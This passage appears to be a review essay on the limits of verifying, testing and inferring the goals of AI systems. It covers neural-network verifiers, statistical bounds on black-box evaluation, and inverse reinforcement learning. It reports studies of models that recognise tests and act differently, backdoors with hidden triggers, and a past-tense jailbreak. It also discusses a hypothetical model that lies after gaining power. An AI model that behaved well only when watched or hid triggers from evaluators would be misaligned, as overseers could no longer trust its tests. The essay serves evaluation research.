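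The proof starts from the coNP-complete problem of determining whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of values to its variables. Given a formula with m variables, Yao constructs a system that takes m bits as input, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The error is 0 if the formula is always true and at least 2^−m if it is not, because the system then acts unsafely on at least one of the 2^m inputs. A verifier for any tolerance below 2^−m could therefore determine whether the formula is always true.

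This argument is correct and closely resembles the one about circuits, but Yao's broader claims rest on definitions that don't match it. Yao defines a system as having expressiveness m if it can produce any combination of yes-or-no answers on any m inputs. The proof requires a system that can compute any formula on m input *bits*, which give 2^m possible inputs. For m = 20, that is more than a million inputs instead of 20. The same mismatch affects Yao's theorem that at most a fraction 2^(−2^m) of possible systems are perfectly safe. There are only 2^m combinations of answers on m inputs, so for m = 10 the fraction would be 1 in 1,024, not about 1 in 10^308 as Yao calculates.

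The threshold is also doubtful. Yao states that verification is manageable while m is below roughly log₂ n and coNP-complete as soon as m is above that. If n is the size of the system's description, this can't be right unless P = NP. A system with m = 2 log₂ n input bits is well past the threshold, but it has only n² possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in polynomial time.

Yao also claims that a tolerance of one in a billion, typical of high-stakes engineering, is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. However, the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m, where m is the number of input bits. This limit shrinks as systems grow, and from 30 input bits upwards it is below one in a billion. Determining exactly whether the error exceeds such a tolerance is still hard in the worst case, because it requires counting unsafe inputs, but developers can estimate the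 error by random testing.

### What current verifiers can check

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A tool called α,β-CROWN came first among eight teams' entries in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and won again in 2026.

α,β-CROWN avoids going through every pattern of on and off units. It starts with the permitted range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits for each unit's total. If both limits are positive, the unit is always on, and if both are negative, it is always off. For each remaining unit, the tool replaces the ReLU with simpler linear bounds, which may be too generous but never exclude a possible output. If the resulting bounds rule out a forbidden output, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem in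 two, one case with a chosen unit on and one with it off, and tries again. In the worst case it has to split on every unit.

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results.

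| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

Progress on ACAS Xu has been fast. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per check.

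A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2025 competition, but failed on many problems about vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the designers of that benchmark had removed the cases that a basic method could prove. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, and all 36 settled cases were counterexamples.

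The image properties are also much narrower than "never outputs X". A typical one is that a network's classification of one image stays the same if the pixels change slightly. Tools proved properties that cover every possible state of a system, but for small control networks with two to six inputs.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision-transformer benchmark, but that benchmark contains few if any known counterexamples, so it would be unlikely to expose a tool that reported false proofs. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results, and one of α,β-CROWN's, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, which can change the verdict in borderline cases.

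Certification still covers only parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine simplified networks that researchers use in place of parts of a language model to interpret it. They prove limits on how far these networks can deviate from the originals when words in a sentence change to synonyms, but only one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model.

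### Typical networks and networks built for verification

As with SAT, worst-case hardness doesn't show how common the hard cases are. Even networks that encode logical formulas can be easy to verify when they are small. Four tools settled all 100 problems in the competition's benchmark of such networks, which used formulas with up to 100 variables. SuperSimple, a basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits a problem, settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It gives up completeness for speed, as other verifiers can.

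How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network is written. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units can be on or off depending on the input, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Developers can also make verification easier. Ladner and Althoff retrained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify, and the deviation they could not rule out fell by about 90%. Such training can make a model less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of problems for a network trained to withstand small changes to an image, and on 1.3% for one trained to withstand changes four times as large. However, the second network classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with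 84% for the first.

Yao argues that worst-case results are the right guide for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals will seek out situations where its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to check the system's network on every input, including the worst case, but it doesn't show that the network itself is a worst case, one that is hard to verify.

The two do occur together when an adversary designs the network. Yao describes a system whose unsafe behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so nobody can efficiently find the trigger from the system's outputs. Someone who can read the weights might find the key. A more careful adversary could store only a scrambled version of the trigger, produced by a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone reading the weights could then see that the network checks its input against a stored value, but would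 have to reverse the function to find an input that triggers the unsafe behaviour.

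## What a finite number of tests can show about risk

Testing takes much less work than proof because it establishes a weaker claim. To prove that a system never outputs X, a verifier may have to search through every input, but a random sample is enough to estimate how often the system outputs X. The sample size needed depends on how precise the estimate must be, not on the size of the system or the number of inputs it accepts.

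### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs a system on n independent inputs and it never outputs X. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, that chance is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

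After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, but the rule never shows that the rate is zero. At a rate just below 3 in 10,000, a system used a billion times would output X about 300,000 times. Großmann warns that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at this scale. Lowering the limit to one in a billion, the tolerance that Yao takes from high-stakes engineering, would require three billion clean tests.

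If some tests fail, the share that fail is an estimate of the failure rate. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of this estimate being off by more than t after n tests is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 tests, the estimate is within about 0.014 of the true rate with 95% confidence.

Both results depend on conditions that are easy to break. The tests must be independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 100 prompts can give a developer much less information than 10,000 separate prompts. The system must stay the same after testing, and the tester must recognise any failure that occurs. Finally, the inputs must come from the deployment distribution, meaning each kind of input is as common in the tests as in real use. This last condition is especially hard to meet because developers want to test a system before anyone uses it.

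### When the tests differ from real use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how far off a risk estimate can be when the tests do not match real use. In one example, developers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, but a customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip.

Srivastava considers a system that behaves differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Three numbers describe the problem:

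- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger.
- L is the loss gap, the difference between the average harm on triggers and on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a system reveals the password X whenever a user writes in Welsh, and never otherwise. One test prompt in 100,000 is in Welsh, so ε = 0.00001. A Welsh council adopts the system, and a tenth of its users' prompts are in Welsh, so δ = 0.1. Revealing X counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, so L = 1. The deployment risk, the average loss in real use, is 0.1. A version without the leak has a risk of 0.

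A tester runs m = 10,000 random tests and has to estimate the deployment risk. Srivastava finds a limit on the tester's accuracy with a method due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which compares two possibilities that are hard to tell apart:

1. A coin toss determines whether the tester receives the safe system, with risk 0, or the unsafe one, with risk δL = 0.1.
2. All m tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.905 here.
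3. When they all miss, both systems produce the same results. The tester can only guess which system it is, and guesses wrong half the time.
4. An estimate that is closer to the wrong system's risk is off by at least half the gap between the two risks, which is δL/2 = 0.05.

Multiplying these numbers gives (1 − ε)^m × ½ × δL/2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.023. Whatever method the tester uses, its expected error is at least that large for at least one of the two systems.

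A more direct calculation doubles the bound. When every test misses the trigger, the tester gives the same estimate for both systems. An estimate r between 0 and 0.1 is off by r if the system is safe and by 0.1 − r if it is unsafe, so the average error is 0.05 for any such r. The bound becomes 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. A tester who ran no tests and answered 0.05 would always be off by 0.05, so running 10,000 tests reduces the average error by at most a tenth.

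The rule of three would mislead this tester. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on the failure rate. That limit is correct for prompts like those in the tests, but the failure rate at the council is more than 300 times higher.

| Random tests | Chance that none is in Welsh | Srivastava's lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.023 |
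| 100,000 | 37% | 0.009 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000001 |

A tester needs about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including a Welsh prompt. This figure is 3/ε, which comes from solving the rule of three for the number of tests. Testing with prompts from the council's own users would reveal the problem much sooner, since 29 of them give the same chance.

The tester can still give a weaker guarantee if they know how different the two distributions are. Their total variation distance, τ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. Srivastava notes that replacing the deployment distribution with another at distance τ changes the risk by at most τL. If the council's prompts differ from the test prompts only in how many are in Welsh, τ is about 0.1, and the tester can safely state that the risk is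 below 0.0003 + 0.1. But the tester cannot learn τ from the tests and has to get it from another source.

### Testers who choose their inputs

A tester who thinks to write in Welsh finds the leak with one query. Srivastava scatters the triggers at random to get a bound that also covers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. Every new input then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, so m queries find one with probability at most mε. The expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

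With the numbers from the Welsh example, this bound is about 0.000002, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the bound for random tests. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so the unsafe system is barely more dangerous than the safe one. The theorem therefore does not show that a resourceful tester can miss a common danger. Srivastava proves separately that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient black-box test can find certain unsafe behaviour, even when that behaviour is common in real use. Without these assumptions, the paper's main claim that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk of such systems is too broad.

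### Must the two systems agree everywhere else?

Le Cam's argument requires the safe and unsafe systems to behave identically on every input that is not a trigger. A program that passes prompts to a language model, and adds X to the reply if the prompt is in Welsh, meets this condition exactly. Two systems can also agree on nearly all inputs without a hidden trigger. For example, Agarwal's two classifiers differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

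A trained network might not meet the condition, because training it to leak X in one language could slightly change its answers in others. Suppose the safe system begins 50% of its English replies with "Certainly" and the unsafe one 52%. In 10,000 tests, chance typically shifts this share by about half a percentage point. A tester who knew both figures could identify the system correctly about 98% of the time without testing it in Welsh.

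The bound does not apply to a system that gives itself away on ordinary inputs. Srivastava states that another result in the paper covers such leaks, but that result relaxes a different assumption, about how much the two systems' outputs differ on triggers, and still requires exact agreement everywhere else. This gap may not help real testers much, because they rarely have a safe twin to compare the system with, so they would not know that 52% was a warning sign. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case systems and do not show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers.

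### Probes that read internal activity

A tester with white-box access can use a probe, a program that reads a system's internal activity and predicts whether the current input is a trigger. Srivastava describes a probe by two probabilities, where α₀ is the probability that it correctly classifies an input that is not a trigger and α₁ is the probability that it correctly classifies one that is. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

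A tester who knows these probabilities can correct for the probe's mistakes. Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9, so γ = 0.8, and a tenth of the inputs in real use are triggers. The probe correctly fires on 9% of all inputs and mistakenly fires on another 9%, for a total of 18%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 10% and dividing by γ gives (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.1, the true share of triggers.

To estimate the whole deployment risk to within t, with a chance of at most η of a larger error, Srivastava gives a sufficient number of samples:

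m ≥ (18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

The tester needs this many inputs from real use and the same number from the test distribution. For γ = 0.8, t = 0.02 and η = 0.05, that is about 385,000 of each. The formula does not include ε, so the probe seems to overcome the rarity of triggers in testing.

However, the comparison with black-box testing is unequal because only the tester with the probe may sample inputs from real use. If a black-box tester could do the same, running the system on about 4,600 of those inputs and averaging the losses would give the same accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality. The advantage therefore comes from the samples rather than the probe. A probe could still be valuable when harm is hard to recognise in a system's outputs.

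The proof of the sample bound also contains an error. Srivastava's formula for correcting the average loss on triggers gives twice the correct value for a probe that never raises a false alarm but misses half the triggers. The figure of 385,000 depends on this proof, which needs repair.

### The evaluation gap

An AI system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evaluation gap".

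Part of the gap arises because many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right answers by a shortcut that would not work elsewhere. Adding questions to such a test makes the score more precise but does not make it a better measure of that ability.

Benchmarks can also miss failures that appear in conversation. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, covering more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

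Testers also cannot anticipate every kind of input. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. As in the Welsh example, the trigger was rare in safety training and tests but easy for any user to produce.

Developers look for such inputs by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risks this way does not show that the risks are low. The rule of three cannot give a failure rate in this case either, because a red team's prompts are not a random sample.

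### Models that recognise tests

The worst trigger for a tester is the absence of a test. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and badly otherwise, would have ε near 0 and δ near 1. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each one came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors.

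Some of this may reflect the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of real transcripts depended on which AI model had written the replies. People can often recognise tests too. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, human participants in an earlier benchmark scored 0.81 on chats, ahead of the best models, and 0.996 on tasks in which an AI acts as an agent.

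This level of recognition is far from the worst case. If a model mistook one test in ten for real use and then misbehaved, about 30 tests would probably expose it. Models also mistake real use for tests. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, six models labelled about half of a set of real coding sessions as tests. But a model could misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it. It would then misbehave less often in real use, but much less often still in tests.

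The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act on that recognition. Researchers have inserted a sentence about being tested into the reasoning that models write before they answer. Across eight models, placing such a sentence at the very start shifted answers to political questions towards noncommittal ones by about 11 percentage points. Placing one a third of the way through had almost no effect, perhaps because the models had already settled on an answer.

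Awareness of being tested can also affect different models in opposite ways. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, changed models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested, then gave them harmful tasks. When the prompt presented the task as real, making Qwen3 less aware raised the share of tasks it carried out from 20% to 42%. For QwQ, making the model more aware raised the share from 36% to 56%, perhaps because harmful actions have no consequences in a test. A test could therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous.

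An Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model, provides similar evidence. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research describes it in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This result is consistent with the model having behaved better because it recognised tests. Another possible explanation is that making the model worse at noticing suspicious content also made it worse at noticing harmful requests.

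Comparing ordinary prompts is less conclusive. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a draft report on 32,170 model runs, found that six models refused prompts from tests 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts from real use. But the two sets contained different prompts, so the gap may exist because prompts written to test safety deserve refusal more often.

Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested may not catch this behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose weights are public. Probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones by the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the probes' scores hardly predicted which outputs did.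 The test prompts differed from the real ones in subject and style, so the probes may have detected those differences rather than any recognition of a test.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show more directly that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning doesn't mention them. They trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless notes in code, more often in test-like settings, then resampled its reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of tests. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in those settings, and a smaller model showed a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers had trained this difference into the models, the experiment shows that the detection method can fail, but not that ordinary models behave this way.

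Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research argues that evaluators now need access to models' internals to test for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research doesn't guarantee that such access will be enough, and the results on probes suggest that it won't always be.

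Developers can also make tests more like real use by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having a new model write its own. This addresses the mismatch at the centre of Srivastava's theorem because the prompts come from real users. However, Li and colleagues found that these conversations still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even after the new model has rewritten the last nine messages. Old conversations also cannot include uses that people will only discover once the new model is available. Adding more conversations would reduce the statistical error but would not remove these differences from real use, just as more observations of an agent's behaviour may never be enough to identify its goals.

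## Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour

An observer can know what an agent does in every situation and still not know what it is trying to achieve. Developers want to know an AI system's goals so that they can predict how it will behave in situations they haven't tested, and an AI system that assists people needs to know what they want, which may differ from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation.

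### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, both hidden from the observer. The planner, which includes the person's reasoning ability and all their biases, turns a reward function into a policy, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The paper generously assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced it.

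Suppose Dana eats chocolate when it is on the table and leaves it alone when it is in the cupboard. Each row below explains this behaviour. The numbers are Dana's rewards for eating the chocolate and for leaving it.

| Explanation | On the table (eat / leave) | In the cupboard (eat / leave) | How Dana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perverse | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower reward |
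| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| Weak-willed | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Takes the higher reward, but always eats chocolate in plain sight |
| Weak-willed, reversed | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lower reward, but always eats chocolate in plain sight |

In the fourth row, Dana wants to avoid chocolate but gives in when she sees it. In the fifth, she wants chocolate but fails to take it whenever it is in the cupboard. Dana's policy is the same in all five rows. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Observing Dana in more situations would therefore not settle what she wants.

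Someone who only wants to predict Dana doesn't need to choose between the rows, but a household robot that can put the chocolate away does. Putting it away raises her reward from 0 to 1 if she is weak-willed, but lowers it from 0 to −1 if the reversed explanation is true. A robot that puts the chocolate away with probability q loses, on average, 1 − q compared with the best choice in the first case and q in the second. At least one of these is ½ or more, so no strategy can guarantee an average loss below half the worst possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that gives the same limit of one half whenever any reward function might be the true one.

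### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

No explanation of a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only an added instruction that applies the planner to the reward function to output the policy. A program for the policy, in turn, needs only a few more lines to produce any of the first three rows of Dana's table. For the rational row, the reward is 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as possible. But they are useless as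 accounts of a person, because they imply that everything she does is exactly what she wants, exactly what she doesn't want, or something she doesn't care about.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an accurate explanation is longer, because it must also specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. For example, an accurate planner would have to include that seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and with the order in which a researcher asks the questions. This part of the argument is a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which would probably solve the original problem.

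A separate result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of every reward in the accurate explanation, and having the planner reverse it back, gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour but has exactly the opposite goal. This adds two minus signs to the program, so even if the accurate explanation were the simplest of all, the opposite one would be almost as simple. If each extra bit halved an explanation's probability, those few extra characters could still be enough to favour the shorter explanation, but which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language.

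### Agents assumed to be rational

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by assuming a planner. They take the agent to be optimal, or to make random errors of a known kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains. It considers an agent that moves between states and earns a reward for each move. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

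Some changes to a reward function do not affect how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. One is multiplying every reward by 100, which is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Another, less obvious change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

Suppose a delivery robot with γ = 0.9 earns 0 for moving from its depot to a corridor and 10 for moving from the corridor to an office, where its task ends. Its total discounted reward from the depot is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the two moves earn 4.5 and 5 instead, but the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The robot's best route doesn't change because, after discounting, it loses as much by leaving the corridor as it gains by entering. An observer who inferred the second reward function would wrongly conclude that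 the robot values reaching the corridor almost as much as making the delivery.

Other changes to a reward function leave the agent's behaviour the same only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and a safe alternative always earns 4. The action earns 5 on average whether A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, or the reverse, so an agent with either reward function chooses it. But if the probability of A rises to 90%, the action earns an average of 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second, and an agent with the second switches to the safe alternative.

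Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that perfectly explains the original behaviour can give that action any average reward in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as in the example, and not only on the action.

People's comparisons can reveal more than their actions do. In one common model, a person compares two short sequences of events and is more likely to pick the worse one when the two are close in value. With unlimited comparisons, an observer can work out the exact reward for every possible move. The person's errors make this possible because their frequency shows how much better one sequence is than another. A person who never made mistakes would reveal which sequence is better but not by how much. The method fails if real errors don't follow the assumed pattern.

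### What several environments reveal

The gamble on A and B suggests a remedy: watching the same agent after the probabilities change. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much this helps for an agent that chooses at random but favours better actions according to a known formula. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The observer learns how often the agent takes each action in each state. The four frequencies in a state must add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers, or 30 across all states. The other 10 numbers in the reward function can take any values.

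Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can usually determine all 40 numbers, apart from a constant added to each, by also watching an agent with the same reward function in a sufficiently different environment or with a different discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two agents are enough. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

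An experimenter who can design an agent's environments needs only a few of them to infer its goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state it reaches. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 70%, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1.

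Each experiment tests all the states at once and halves the remaining uncertainty, so 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001 require only about 30 experiments. But no experiment can rule out that the agent values all states equally and behaves as it does by coincidence, so Amin and Singh assume that it values some states more than others. The method also works only if the agent is rational, and it does not protect against a planner like Dana's.

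### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even a rational agent with a known goal can be unpredictable, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that has a model of how its environment works and chooses whatever that model predicts will be best. They assume that the AI has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in its training environment, and calculate what an observer can infer about its choices in a new environment.

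In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. B works for all of these patients and A for half. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that keeps everyone's blood pressure healthy. It may seem obvious that the AI will choose B.

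However, the training data contain no evidence about how the other 60% of patients would respond if their blood pressure were healthy, so the AI could believe anything about them. It may expect B to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. It may therefore expect B to do anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that match the training data exactly. An AI with the first model would expect B to work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, and would choose B. An AI with the second would expect B to work for 40% and A for 80%, and would choose A.

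The same calculation shows when an observer can predict the AI's choice. The observer can rule out A if B's lead among patients who already had healthy blood pressure, measured as a percentage of all patients, is larger than the percentage of patients who did not have it. Here the lead is 20 points and the share is 60%, so the observer cannot rule out A. With the same success rates, more than two-thirds of the training patients would need healthy blood pressure before an observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any choice if the observer has no information about how the new environment differs from the old one.

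Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, B could be anywhere from about 60 points worse than A to 90 points better. If the AI instead pursues a proxy for health that is good in at least 90% of the cases in which the true measure is good, the range is 64 points worse to 82 points better. Data from several environments and knowledge of causes both narrow the range. For example, if the observer knew that the AI regarded the patients with healthy blood pressure as typical of everyone, the observer could infer that the AI expects B to work for all patients and A for half, and so would choose B.

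Bellot and colleagues also examine whether an AI's behaviour can reveal if it regards its decisions as fair. They call a decision fair if its expected benefit to a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The difference in benefit could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Observing the AI's behaviour narrows this to a range of width 1 that always includes 0. Behaviour therefore cannot show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

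Behaviour gives more information about harm, defined as choosing a treatment for a patient who would have done better on the other. If the alternative works for a proportion *a* of patients and the chosen treatment for a proportion *b*, the AI must believe that it harms at least max(0, *a* − *b*) of them and at most min(*a*, 1 − *b*). In the training environment, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so an AI that chooses B could believe that it harms between 0% and 40% of patients. The formula printed in the paper gives the same range for these numbers but is wrong in general. If both treatments always worked, the formula would put the harm at 100%, although nobody would be harmed.

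### Arvan's argument

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches the much broader conclusion that no evidence can reliably show that a language model is aligned with human values. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Both rules fit all the data from before that date. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with any of the infinitely many later dates.

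This is correct, but it is true of every prediction. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. By the same logic, no engineer could reliably infer that a bridge will hold next year. Arvan's alternative to safety testing, which is to control AI with police, military and social incentives as societies do with people, would also fail, because the belief that incentives will keep working rests on finite past evidence too.

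The infinite number of misaligned rules doesn't make misalignment likely either, because infinitely many harmless rules also fit the data, such as telling the truth until some date and then telling it in rhyme. To compare the two groups, an observer has to give each rule a probability. Occam's razor helps here because a rule with an arbitrary date takes longer to describe than the same rule without one. It couldn't help with Dana, since the misleading explanations of Dana's behaviour are about as short as the accurate one, or shorter.

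The argument is stronger for AI than for emeralds when there is a specific reason to expect the AI's behaviour to change. One such reason is that many language models can distinguish tests from real use. Training could reward the rule "behave well during tests", which is short and doesn't depend on an arbitrary date. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses models whose behaviour depends on some sign that a test is under way. If such models can follow sufficiently varied policies, a finite set of tests identifies only a group of policies that behave identically in those tests and may differ elsewhere.

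Arvan also points out that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would behave if it did. As with the medical AI, the condition that matters is missing from the data. This is a good reason to distrust tests of how a model would use such power, but it doesn't justify the same doubt about everything a model does.

According to Arvan, studying a model's internal workings cannot help, because this too yields only finite evidence. But a fixed program is also finite, so all of it can in principle be read. If a short program contains no instruction that depends on the date or on who has power, someone who reads all of it can prove that it will never switch from truth to lies on those grounds. Reading a large neural network this thoroughly may take far too much computation, but the necessary evidence is still available.

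### Assumptions and evidence from inside the agent

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, which cannot be learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest building a small number of them into AI systems.

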